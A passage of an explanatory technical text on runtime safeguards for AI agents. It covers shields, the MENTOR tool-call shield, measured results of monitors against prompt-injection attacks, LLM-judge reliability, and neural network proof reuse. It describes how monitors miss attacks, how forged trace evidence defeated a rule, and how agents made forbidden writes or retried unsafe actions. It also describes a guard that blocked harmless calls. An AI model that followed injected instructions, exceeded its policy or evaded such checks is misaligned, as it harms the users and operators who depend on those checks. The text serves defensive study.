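With a shield during training, the robot never falls down the stairs, even early on when it tries actions almost at random. It also spends no trials on actions the shield rules out, which can speed up learning. However, it can't discover a good route that the shield's model wrongly treats as dangerous. It also may not learn to avoid the stairs, since it never experiences a fall, so removing the shield after training would be risky. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield during and after training, and give conditions under which the learning algorithm still provably reaches an optimal policy.

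A shield added after training doesn't affect learning, and developers can put it around a model another company trained. But because the agent learned without the shield, it may strongly prefer a forbidden action. The shield will then keep correcting it, perhaps steering it into situations it rarely met in training, and performance can drop even if every correction is right. If the shield only blocks actions and doesn't choose replacements, the agent may keep trying the same blocked action until it runs out of time.

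### MENTOR: shielding an agent that uses tools

This kind of stalling is a common problem for language-model agents. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that also suggests what to do next. It is for agents that must follow a written manual and works on already trained models.

In the main example, a travel manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. A language model translates the manual into temporal-logic rules and constraints on the arguments of tool calls. Another model writes test traces, and the two models revise the rules until the rules agree with the tests. A program then turns the temporal rules into a game between the agent and its environment. At each point in the game, the program marks the calls that would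 break a rule and those that would make progress on an unmet requirement.

Suppose a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago without giving an urgent reason. The agent tries to book a train without checking the distance, so the shield blocks the call and suggests checking it first. The distance is 700 km, which permits a flight. When the agent tries to book business class, the shield suggests the same flight in economy. It also prevents the agent from declaring the task finished before a booking has succeeded.

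In one version, the agent receives this advice as text. A second version also changes the model's word probabilities so that it can't start writing the name of a forbidden tool and is more likely to write the name of a useful one.

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted how often all five runs succeeded. The table shows the results on MANTRA with text advice. MANTRA is a benchmark they had developed earlier, with 43 to 57 tasks in each area.

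| Task area | GPT-5.4 mini: no shield | GPT-5.4 mini: MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5: no shield | Claude Haiku 4.5: MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are five to eight percentage points, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. On the banking tasks of AgentOrca, a benchmark from another group, the weakest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, gained most, rising from 0% to 76%. The stronger Qwen3.6 rose from 82% to 90%. On MANTRA, by contrast, text advice worked best for stronger models, which can act on it, and sometimes did little for Llama 3.1. Changing the word probabilities helped Llama 3.1 more there, raising its results from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%, depending on the task area.

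Comparison with other guards supports giving advice. On the operations tasks, the small model Qwen3 succeeded in 62% of single runs without a guard and 80% with MENTOR, but 34% with DynaGuard, which uses a language model as judge. In one airline run, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly judged that the manual required the user's confirmation. With Qwen3.6, however, AgentSpec did slightly better than MENTOR in single runs in two of the four areas.

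On one benchmark's patient-registration tasks, MENTOR also prevented a fault that the grader missed because it did not check the arguments of tool calls. In 68% of the runs that Qwen3 passed without the shield, it had registered a patient with details that contradicted its own earlier lookups. With text advice from the shield, no passing run had this fault.

### The model and the sensors

The guarantee of a shield or a Simplex switch covers only what its model of the environment includes. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 5. The switch designed for a dry road lets the car continue when it is 54.35 metres from the wall, and half a second later the car may be 44.1 metres away and moving at 21 m/s. It would need about 55 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall at about 9.4 m/s. Engineers could design for the wet road from the start, but the car would then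 brake unnecessarily in dry weather.

If the model allows the cleaning robot to slide two extra cells instead of one, the computation eventually removes every cell, so no shield exists. If the model rules out the longer slide but the robot can slide that far, the shield will allow moves that may end in the stairwell.

The guarantee also assumes that the switch or shield receives the correct state, which for a car depends on contracts about its perception system. MENTOR similarly depends on a language model, the labeler, to translate requests and free-text results into the terms of the rules. In the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 was the labeler, but on only 5% when Qwen3 was its own labeler. Without a shield, Qwen3 succeeded on 33% of tasks under a stricter test that required success in all five runs, so it did worse with a shield that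 relied on its own labels than with no shield.

Finally, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the switch and the backup controller execute in every cycle. If the operating system they share with the primary controller crashes, the guarantee can fail.

### Large environments

Exact computation quickly becomes impossible. A robot and five people in a room of 100 cells can be arranged in 100⁶ ways, which gives a trillion states even if their speeds are ignored. Designers usually use a coarser model that leaves out whatever the safety rule doesn't depend on. The model must still include everything the real environment could do that matters to the rule, or the guarantee is lost. MENTOR's game is manageable because it tracks only facts such as whether the agent has checked the distance, not the full text of the conversation.

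A shield can also be computed piece by piece during operation, as in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020). *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) addresses the case where no model is available beforehand. A shield based only on observed behaviour gives weaker assurance than one computed from a trusted model, because it can hardly protect against dangers unlike any seen so far.

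Probabilistic shields allow a small risk instead of requiring safety against every possible response. If a two-cell slide happens once in a thousand moves, such a shield could let the robot go left from cell 3, which is the least dangerous choice there. But over a thousand moves that each carry a 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one accident is 63%. The limit on risk therefore has to apply to the whole period of use, not just to each move.

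### When there is no safe fallback

Many digital tasks have no safe fallback state comparable to a parked car or a safe circle. Stopping the office agent is safe under the rule against leaks, because unsent data stays inside the company. But if a policy blocks the agent after it has issued a refund and before it has recorded the refund and told the customer, the accounts will be wrong. A Simplex design would hand control to a simple verified program, but a program that could take over any half-handled complaint and finish it would need to be almost as capable as the agent.

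One option is rollback, which restores the state from before the task began. It works well for files and databases that the company controls, especially if changes stay provisional until the whole task is complete. Rollback can't recall an email that a customer has read, and a payment may be hard to reverse.

Another fallback is safe termination. The agent stops, loses its permissions, and passes the case to a clerk with a list of what it has and hasn't done. This is safe only if a clerk picks up the case before a deadline passes.

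It is better to avoid getting stuck. MENTOR partly does this by blocking any call that would leave no way to complete the task within the rules. This condition is weaker than the cleaning robot's, which ensures that the robot can stay safe whatever the environment does. A booking that is possible in principle may still fail every time the agent tries it. After 25 tool calls on MANTRA, the shield therefore lets the agent finish even if a duty is still open, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent fulfils its duties.

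The office could also require the agent to prepare the accounts entry and the customer's message, check that both systems are working, and only then issue the refund. Until that last step, the company can still undo everything.

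## How well runtime layers work when measured

A runtime governance layer can fail by letting a harmful action through or by stopping a harmless one. Researchers measure how often each failure happens by replaying recorded traces through a monitor, running agents with the layer switched on, or testing their own systems on tasks they selected. Reported results range from complete protection with almost no drawbacks to no significant benefit, and much of this variation seems to come from differences between the tests rather than between the layers.

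### Five rules replayed over recorded traces

A replay runs no agent, so it takes little compute and tests every rule on the same behaviour. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested five temporal rules this way in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Most of their traces came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel, office and workplace-chat tasks while some of the text it reads contains planted instructions. The benchmark records whether each of these attacks succeeded.

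All five rules have the form

G(risky action → O approval),

where O means "at some earlier step". The risky actions are deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a device or setting.

In the recorded runs of GPT-4o without any defence, 1,931 attacks succeeded. At least one rule fired in 1,354 of them, or 70.1%. The rules also fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs, a benign firing rate of 29.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 38%. Across 22 models, detection ranged from 48% to 92% and benign firing from 17% to 35%. The kind of task made an even bigger difference:

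| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Workplace chat | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

A rule that flags transfers catches nearly every attack on a banking agent, but it also flags most legitimate work because customers often ask the agent to move money. Few travel runs involve payments or outgoing messages, so the rules rarely flag anything there.

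An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. In 1,012 of the successful attacks (52.4%), a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 342 (17.7%), a rule fired only at that call, which would still be in time for a layer that checks each call before letting it run. In the other 577 (29.9%), no rule fired.

Kekatos and colleagues ran the same rules on STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that build up harm from a chain of innocent-looking calls. The rules flagged the final harmful action in 347 chains, or 71.8%. Four monitoring programs, one of them with a machine-checked algorithm, flagged the same number, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the result. The 136 missed chains ended in actions that none of the five rules covers, such as editing a spam filter. On R-Judge, a third collection, the rules barely distinguished unsafe records from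 safe ones, flagging 23.6% and 16.3% respectively. Many of the unsafe cases in R-Judge consist of harmful text, such as bad advice, which can't be identified from the type of action.

### Rules about history without a history

The rules are meant to separate approved actions from unapproved ones, but none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval. The user gives one instruction at the start and the agent then works alone, so every risky action counts as unapproved. As Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge, the rules therefore reduce to a list of risky action types, and a keyword filter would have produced the same verdicts. None of the three collections contains real timestamps either, so they can't be used to test a rule such as "the consent must be less than 24 hours old".

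This is a gap in the benchmarks rather than in temporal logic. The same researchers looked at τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a simulated customer keeps replying to the agent. In 52.5% of its 1,980 traces, the customer gives explicit permission before the agent changes any data. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so they couldn't use it to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

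Sorting tools into risky types by keyword introduced an error. The keyword "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, also matched "Slack", so inviting someone to Slack counted as an approval and stopped the rules from firing for the rest of the run. The figures above are corrected for this error. An alternative mapping that uses hand-assigned labels for 54 tools raises detection to 79.9% and benign firing to 43.9%.

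Guards that use a trained model make a similar mistake. *StepGuard* (2026) analyses 307 false alarms from its own guard and attributes 43.6% of them to harmless uses of sensitive tools.

A rule can do better if it uses the history in the traces. One refined banking rule flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data, much as φ₂ checks the recipient of an email. Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule lowered the false alarm rate on harmless runs from 44% to 24%, while detection fell only from 79.2% to 70%. That is a difference of five false alarms, because there were only 25 harmless banking runs. Pooling the runs of all models gives firmer evidence, with the refinement removing an alarm from 75 of 700 harmless runs.

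Such a rule is only as reliable as the trace, and attackers can influence some of what a trace contains. Forged evidence about where a payee came from defeated the refined rule in almost every case tested. The rule regained its full strength against these attacks once it accepted only values from lookups the agent had actually made. It gave identical results before and after this repair on traces without forgeries, so only a test with an attacker could have exposed the difference.

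### How many alarms are true

Suppose the company runs its office agent 10,000 times and 1% of the runs contain a successful attack. At the replay's average rates, the monitor flags about 70 of the 100 attacks and about 2,900 of the 9,900 other runs. The share of true alarms is

70 / (70 + 2,900) ≈ 2.4%.

If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, 2.4% of the alarms would be true, and a clerk would have to review about 42 alarms to find one attack. If one run in ten did, 21% would be true. The refined banking rule does little better at the 1% rate, where 2.9% of its alarms would be true. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the five rules could help select runs for human review but should not block actions. Even for review, 2.4% is very low, because people who see about 40 false alarms for every real one tend to stop reading carefully.

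For half of the alarms to be true at the same detection rate, the share of harmless runs that trigger an alarm would have to fall to about 0.7%. The replay's 123 harmless runs are too few to show that any monitor meets this standard. Even if a monitor raised no alarms on them, the 3/n rule would show only that its rate is below 2.4%. To show a rate of about 0.7% or less, a tester would need about 420 harmless runs with no alarms.

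### When the evaluators disagree

All these rates depend on labels of which runs went wrong. AgentDojo supplies such labels, but a company has to produce its own, and many companies ask a language model to judge the transcripts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this practice on 2,160 customer-service episodes from tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The agent serves airline or shop customers and must follow a written policy.

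Im scored every episode in four ways. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database with a stored correct answer. A language-model judge reads the transcript, and a second version of the judge also receives the policy. The fourth evaluator is a simple rule that checks whether the task required a database change and whether the agent made one.

When the judge scored the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of episodes. It erred mostly by being too lenient, passing 929 of the 1,007 episodes that failed the benchmark's scoring.

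To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand. They confirmed 11 forbidden writes, in which the agent changed the database when it should have refused. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation against policy, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it had the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge, passed 6 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered fully correct.

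The simple rule caught all 11 and failed only 2 of those 55. However, it used the benchmark's answers to determine whether each task called for a write, and a deployed service has no such answers. A company could specify in advance whether some types of request call for a write, but the agent often has to decide whether a particular reservation may be cancelled. The rule was also bound to catch all 11, because an episode counted among them only if the agent had made a write that the task did not call for. The rule missed 29 of the 53 episodes in which the annotators judged the decision about a write wrong, mostly because the task called for a write but the agent got its content or timing wrong.

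### Three checks that brought no clear benefit

Im also tested three action checks, adding them one at a time. In the first configuration, a language model checked the evidence for each write, but the system only logged the model's objections. The second let the agent revise a rejected write up to twice. The third also blocked any write that still failed and handed the case to a person.

Without checks, the agents made forbidden writes in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%), almost all of them in the airline tasks. The full set of checks brought no statistically significant reduction. For GPT-4.1 on the shop tasks, the trend went the wrong way. Under the simple rule, 17 episodes that had succeeded without checks failed with them, and only 4 went from failure to success. That difference isn't significant either after correcting for the eight comparisons Im made.

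A likely cause, based on the traces, is that the verifying model saw only a digest of recent messages, each cut to 800 characters. In the shop tasks, 59% of tool results were longer than that. In one episode, an order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the verifier could not confirm that the order was still pending. It rejected a legitimate change to the order five times, and the layer then ended the episode. In another episode, the digest left out the step in which the customer had proved their identity. Im did not fix the digest and repeat the experiment, so nobody knows how much of the poor result the digest explains.

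### Precise and imprecise checks

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports a much better result on the same airline tasks, using four short programs that read the database directly. When the agent tries to cancel a booking, for example, one program looks up the fare, the time of booking, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. With these checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a larger repetition with new random seeds. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was not repeated.

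Blocking can raise success here because the airline's tools accept any well-formed call. Without a block, a forbidden cancellation goes through with no error and makes the final result wrong. A refusal that includes a reason gives the agent another chance. The checks added little for the shop, whose tools already refuse many forbidden calls.

The four checks varied widely in precision. One was right in all 161 of its firings and accounted for nearly all of the gain, while another was right in only 5% of its firings. Reddy and colleagues conclude that developers should audit the precision of each check separately. They repeated the experiment on the same 50 tasks, which rules out lucky random seeds as the cause of the gain but doesn't show that the checks would help on new tasks.

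The two studies show that a check needs access to the facts on which its decision depends. They don't establish that programs make better checks than language models, because the studies differ in several other ways, including the agent models, and Im's verifier might have done well with complete evidence.

The choice of condition matters as much as access to the facts. Suppose the office agent has read that a refund is approved, and before it pays, a colleague either adds a note to the record or withdraws the approval. Only the withdrawal makes the refund wrong. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, staged many such pairs of changes for 16 operations on a real database and compared three checks:

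| The check blocks the action if | Harmless changes blocked | Unlisted dangers caught |
|---|---|---|
| anything tracked in the system has changed | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| the record in question has changed | 80% | 3 of 5 |
| a listed safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 0 of 5 |

All three checks prevented every unsafe write that the listed conditions covered. The check on listed conditions was by far the most precise, but it let through all five dangers deliberately left off the list, such as an expired approval. The cruder checks caught three of these because they react to changes without interpreting them. A company that can't confidently list its safety conditions may therefore prefer a crude check for rare, irreversible actions and accept the false alarms.

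### What developers report for their own systems

AgentSpec's results are much better than the replay's. Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a coding agent, a household robot and a self-driving car. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The car obeyed the law in all eight driving scenarios.

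Wang and colleagues report that the rules stopped over 90% of the coding agent's unsafe programs. Their table lists 422 attempts to run code, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code lacked the fault the test had asked for. On inspection, Wang and colleagues judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run.

Wang and colleagues wrote the rules to fit these tests, working from detailed descriptions of the risks. The results therefore show that AgentSpec can express the necessary rules, but not how well someone could anticipate risks that nobody has described yet. A better indication comes from rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a tenth of the cases, which stopped 87% of the remaining risky programs. o1's driving rules, written without examples, prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. For the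 robot, the paper gives 95.56% as both the precision of the rules and the share of risky cases they stopped. It also reports a recall of 70.96%, which conflicts with the second figure because recall is the share of risky cases stopped. The lower figure may be the right one.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) also tests Progent, the system that keeps a changing list of permissions, against a new rival system on AgentDojo tasks, using hand-written policies. No attack succeeded against either, and under attack the two completed nearly the same share of tasks, about 59% in banking and 87 to 89% in office work. In their own evaluation, Shi and colleagues let GPT-4o write and update the task-specific policies, which is a harder test of the complete system.

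### Task completion, delay and cost

Studies that run the agent with the layer active can measure what enforcement does to useful work. The effects differ in direction as well as size:

| Layer | Tasks | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Database checks, GPT-4o mini | Airline service | +12.4 points |
| Database checks, GPT-5.2 | Airline service | +10.4 points |
| Operating-system layer, average of four models | Mixed agent tasks | −0.7 points |
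| AgentSpec | Safe household tasks | −4.4 points |
| Strict list of permitted payees | Banking | −20 points |

The operating-system layer in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) usually cuts off only the offending process or connection, so the agent notices the failure and tries something else. One of the four models triggered comparatively many false alarms, but they did little harm. A single mistake by the payee list in *aiAuthZ* (2026) did more damage because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. A rule that blocks unknown payees will always have this problem, however good its records are.

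In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers compared 300 runs of a coding agent with and without 15 learned rules. They found that the rules prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs, and in 100 of these the agent still finished all the harmless work. In 55 runs the agent left some harmless work unfinished, often because it gave up after a rule blocked an action, although it could have continued with the rest. In 7 runs the rules made safety worse.

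Results therefore depend heavily on what happens after a block. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that helping the agent recover from a refusal raised task completion by 16 percentage points on one benchmark without letting more attacks succeed. Elkoussy and Perez tested two forms of enforcement on seven models. Blocking with a warning, a mode of AgentLTL, improved rule compliance for five models. Ending the run after repeated violations was less successful. For instance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.60 without enforcement, 0.87 with warnings and 0.53 with forced stops.

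The wording of a refusal also affects whether an agent retries an unsafe action. In Zheng and colleagues' database experiments on changed records, agents told only that the record had a new version retried the unsafe action in 48% of cases. The figure was 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and the current value. The experiments used small open models, and stronger ones may need less explanation.

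Delay is rarely an obstacle for rule-based layers. AgentSpec takes one to three milliseconds to evaluate its conditions, in runs that last 10 to 25 seconds. The operating-system layer needs about 21 milliseconds once per session. SecureClaw's policy check takes about 15 milliseconds on one machine and 150 when several machines share it, compared with half a second or more for a call to a language model. Layers that call a language model add more delay and also use tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports that its defence, which plans tool use in isolation, was slower than Progent but used less than half as many tokens. The longest delays probably arise when a rule requires an answer from a person, but the tests of AgentSpec exclude that waiting time.

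### Why the results disagree

Replaying recorded traces counts a layer's alarms, whereas a live test shows how the agent responds to them. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that traces recorded without a layer need not determine how safe and useful an agent will be with one. Two agents might produce the same traces when nothing stops them, but respond differently to a block: one asks the customer for confirmation, and the other looks for a different way to do the same thing. A benign firing rate of 29% could therefore mean that the agent loses 29% of its harmless tasks, or hardly any if it recovers well.

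Live tests have a different weakness because they measure the model and the layer together. In the banking test in *aiAuthZ*, two models from 2026 resisted every attack without any defence, so the layer could affect the score only by reducing the number of completed tasks. That test had only 20 attacks per condition, but the problem grows as models improve. A layer tested with an old model looks more useful than it would be with a new one, and a useless layer can go unnoticed if the new model resists the attacks by itself.

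Benchmarks with a fixed set of attacks also overstate the strength of defences that suit those attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a filter that stopped every attack in a fixed set but missed some that were adapted to it. The filter also prevented the agent from doing much of its ordinary work.

Attack success rates from different papers may not be comparable, even on the same benchmark, because researchers include different attacks and define success differently. *AGENTCAP* (2026) restores two travel attacks that Progent's published code leaves out, so that both systems face the same 949 attacked runs. *Bounded Agents* measures attack success on 609 runs because it includes only attacks that require a harmful tool call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives two success rates for the same runs, one from the benchmark's scoring and one that treats an attack as failed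 if the policy refused every identifiable call the attacker wanted.

*Sapien* (2026) proposes testing the policy separately from the model, by checking whether the policy would permit an attack regardless of whether the agent would fall for it. An attack counts as successful if the policy allows the benchmark's own sequence of harmful calls, or if another language model, given the policy and the attacker's goal, finds a different sequence that the policy allows. The runtime layer therefore gets no credit when the model itself resists an attack. The search can miss a sequence that a more capable attacker would find, so a low attack success rate does not prove that the policy is safe.

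## Verifying a neural network again after it changes

The company can give its office agent a new model without redoing the proof about the email component, because that proof doesn't depend on the model. But a proof about a neural network itself covers only one set of weights. If developers retrain the network, or round its weights to make it run faster, the proof no longer applies. Verifying a single property can take days, and networks change often, so researchers have looked for ways to apply parts of an earlier verification to the new version, an approach called proof reuse.

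### What verifiers prove

Most proofs about networks concern local robustness, the property that Păsăreanu and colleagues proved for most of their regions in a collision-avoidance system. If the input x₀ is a photograph of a cat, the region I(x₀) around it might contain every image in which each pixel's brightness differs from the original by at most ε. The verifier then tries to prove that

N(z) ⊨ ψ for every z in I(x₀),

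where N is the network and ψ is usually the condition that the label stays the same. Such a proof doesn't show that the label is right.

### From intervals to a tree of cases

Verifiers mostly work by bound propagation. They compute, layer by layer, a range for each neuron that contains every value it can take for inputs in the region.

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Two neurons first compute

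a = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 and b = x₁ − x₂.

Each neuron then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output is y = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), and the network's label stays the same as long as y is positive.

The value of a lies in [0.5, 2.5], so ReLU doesn't change it. The value of b lies in [−1, 1], which ReLU turns into [0, 1]. The output y therefore lies in [0.5 − 1, 2.5 − 0] = [−0.5, 2.5]. This range includes negative numbers, so the verifier hasn't proved the property, although y never actually falls below 0.5. The interval is too wide because it combines the lowest a, which requires x₁ = 0, with the highest b, which requires x₁ = 1.

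The verifier can avoid some of this loss by tracking formulas instead of ranges. This is easy for neuron a, because ReLU(a) equals a throughout the region. Neuron a is stable, meaning that its interval doesn't cross zero. Neuron b is unstable. ReLU(b) equals b for some inputs and 0 for others, so no single linear formula describes it, and the verifier has to approximate or split.

To approximate, it can use the fact that ReLU(b) is never more than (b + 1)/2 when b is between −1 and 1. This gives

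y ≥ a − (b + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ ≥ 0,

which is better than −0.5 but still doesn't prove that y is positive. To split, the verifier treats two cases separately. If b ≥ 0, then y = a − b = 0.5 + 2x₂. If b < 0, then y = a = 0.5 + x₁ + x₂. In both cases y is at least 0.5, which completes the proof.

This kind of approximation is sound because it can only make the range too wide. Splitting is exact but can take a lot of computation, because k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, which is more than a billion for 30 neurons.

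Branch-and-bound combines the two methods. The verifier first computes an approximate bound for the whole region. If the bound is too weak, the verifier splits one neuron into two cases and computes a new bound for each, then splits again wherever the bound is still too weak. The result is a tree whose leaves are the cases that needed no further split. The leaves together cover the whole region, so proving the property for each leaf proves it for the region. If the verifier finds an actual input that violates the property, it stops and reports that input as a counterexample. The running time depends largely on which neuron the verifier splits first, and it has to guess this using a rule of thumb.

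### Starting from the old tree

Verifying a slightly changed network usually requires a tree similar to the one used for the original. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces IVAN, a tool that stores the old network's tree and starts from it when verifying the new network.

In the paper's worked example, the old tree has four splits and five leaves. Verifying the changed network from scratch takes nine bound computations, one for each node. IVAN can skip the four splits, where the bound was too weak last time and probably would be again, and check only the five leaves.

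IVAN can improve on this by pruning the tree. For each old split, it calculates how much the lower bound rose in each of the two branches and takes the smaller rise. The first split in the example had achieved little, so IVAN removes it along with one of its branches. Three leaves remain, and all three checks succeed. If a check fails, IVAN splits further, favouring neurons that were useful in the old proof. A bad pruning choice can make verification slower but not unsound, because the leaves of the smaller tree still cover the whole region.

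Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits. For image classifiers with up to about 9,500 neurons, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch. For ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, it was 3.8 times as fast. In one hard case, the time fell from 76 seconds to under 2 because pruning had cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28. Easy proofs became slightly slower.

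IVAN sped up verification more when the weights changed less. On each of the five image classifiers, the speedup was larger after rounding the weights to 16 bits (1.9 to 4.4 times) than after rounding them to 8 bits (1.3 to 2.0 times), which alters them more. IVAN would therefore probably help less after substantial retraining. It also requires the new network to have the same architecture as the old one.

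### When an old proof still holds

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) gives conditions under which most of an old proof remains valid, so the verifier doesn't have to build a new tree. The conditions assume that the verifier has stored a range Sᵢ for each layer i, such that each layer maps its stored range into the next one and the last range contains only safe outputs.

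If developers have fine-tuned the network, the verifier checks whether each new layer still maps the old range Sᵢ into Sᵢ₊₁. Every check involves only one layer, so the checks are simple and can run in parallel. If one fails, the verifier computes a wider range for that layer and propagates it through the following layers until one of the old ranges contains the result. In the worst case, none does, and the whole network needs a new proof.

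Developers may also need to extend a proof to more inputs, for example after a car meets conditions that the original proof didn't cover. The verifier then only has to show that, after the first few layers, the additional inputs produce values within the ranges stored from the old proof. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, the stored range for a neuron in the second layer is [0, 12]. When the upper limit of both inputs rises from 1 to 1.1, simple intervals give [0, 12.4], which is too wide. An exact calculation for just these two layers shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still applies.

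A cruder method uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Suppose the old outputs lie in [1, 8], outputs from −10 to 10 are safe, and every new input is within 0.02 of an old one. If the Lipschitz constant is 100, the output can change by at most 100 × 0.02 = 2. The new outputs therefore lie in [−1, 10], so the network is still safe.

Cheng and Yan tried their conditions on a one-tenth-scale car that uses a camera to follow a track. Rechecking the network for a wider set of inputs took between 0.2% and 5% of the original time. Rechecking it after fine-tuning took between 4% and 38%, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. The results come from four small updates. They cover only the last part of the network, because the verification tools of the time couldn't handle the layers that process the image.

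### Templates and their limits

Stored ranges can also speed up further proofs about the same network. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) calls such a range a template. The verifier has already proved that every value inside the template, which belongs to a middle layer, leads to the right label. For a new region of inputs, the verifier computes ranges up to that layer. If the result lies inside the template, the proof is finished and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

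Fischer and colleagues compared two kinds of region in a five-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. One allowed a small change to every pixel, and the other allowed any change within a patch of 2 × 2 pixels. The first region doesn't contain the second at the input, but it did in 61% of cases after the first layer and in 83% after the fifth. This is partly because ranges become looser from layer to layer. The researchers also suspect that the network gradually discards pixel details that don't matter for recognising the digit.

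Later work adapted templates to slightly changed networks, but it was unclear how widely templates help. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied this systematically in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. They used networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, trained in six ways on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each image, they generated up to about a thousand regions, for instance by letting 1 to 30 randomly chosen pixels take any value.

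They estimate the speedup from templates as

S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L).

Here L is the number of layers, k the layer with the templates, m the number of templates, r the number of regions to verify, and ρ the share of regions that fall inside a template. Creating one template takes λ times as much computation as verifying one region. The computation needed to compare a region with one template is η, and the computation needed for one layer is ν. The second and third terms in the denominator are the computation used to create templates and compare regions with them, and the last term is the computation saved.

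Suppose a network has seven layers and two templates at layer 3, and the verifier has to check 1,000 regions. Assume also that λ is 10 and that a comparison costs a fifth as much as computing a layer. Making the templates then adds 10 × 2/1,000 = 0.02, and consulting them adds 0.2 × 2/7 ≈ 0.057. If 80% of regions fall inside a template, the saving is 0.8 × 4/7 ≈ 0.457, so

S = 1 / (1.077 − 0.457) ≈ 1.61.

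If only 5% do, the saving drops to about 0.029 and S = 1 / (1.077 − 0.029) ≈ 0.95, so verification takes about 5% longer than it would without templates. In this example, templates break even at a share of about 13.5%.

The share depends largely on which neurons are unstable. A neuron is unstable in a region if its interval there crosses zero, and it is then also unstable in any template that contains the region. A template for many regions therefore has all of their unstable neurons. The verifier must approximate each one, and with too many approximations it can no longer prove that the template is safe.

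Das and colleagues measure this problem by the share of a layer's neurons that are jointly stable, meaning stable in at least a given fraction of the regions. Suppose 20 regions each make 10 of a layer's 200 neurons unstable. If they are the same 10 every time, 95% of the neurons are stable in every region, and one template might cover all the regions. If each region affects a different 10, no neuron is stable in every region, and a template covering all the regions would probably be useless.

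In most of the networks, layers with more jointly stable neurons also had more regions inside the template. In two of the CIFAR-10 networks, however, early layers had many jointly stable neurons but few matches, because the intervals still differed too much in position and width.

Das and colleagues then built FastCert, a tool that tries templates on 200 sample regions per image and uses them only where the formula predicts a gain. Across 48 combinations of network and method, it was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier approach, which always uses one template at each of two fixed layers. Compared with using no templates, FastCert ranged from 4% slower to 2.1 times as fast, with a simple average of about 1.24 times as fast. The earlier approach was up to 14% slower than using no templates. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, almost no regions matched a template, so the best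 FastCert could do was switch templates off.

### Training networks so that proofs are easier

Templates matched more often in networks with certified training, which aims to make a network easy to verify. This method computes bounds on the network's output for a region around each training image, then adjusts the weights so that even the worst output within these bounds has the right label. In the two-neuron example, training might reduce the weight of b in the output from 1 to 0.4. Simple intervals would then prove that y is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 without a split. Adversarial training, a more common method, searches for inputs that fool the network and trains on those, without computing bounds.

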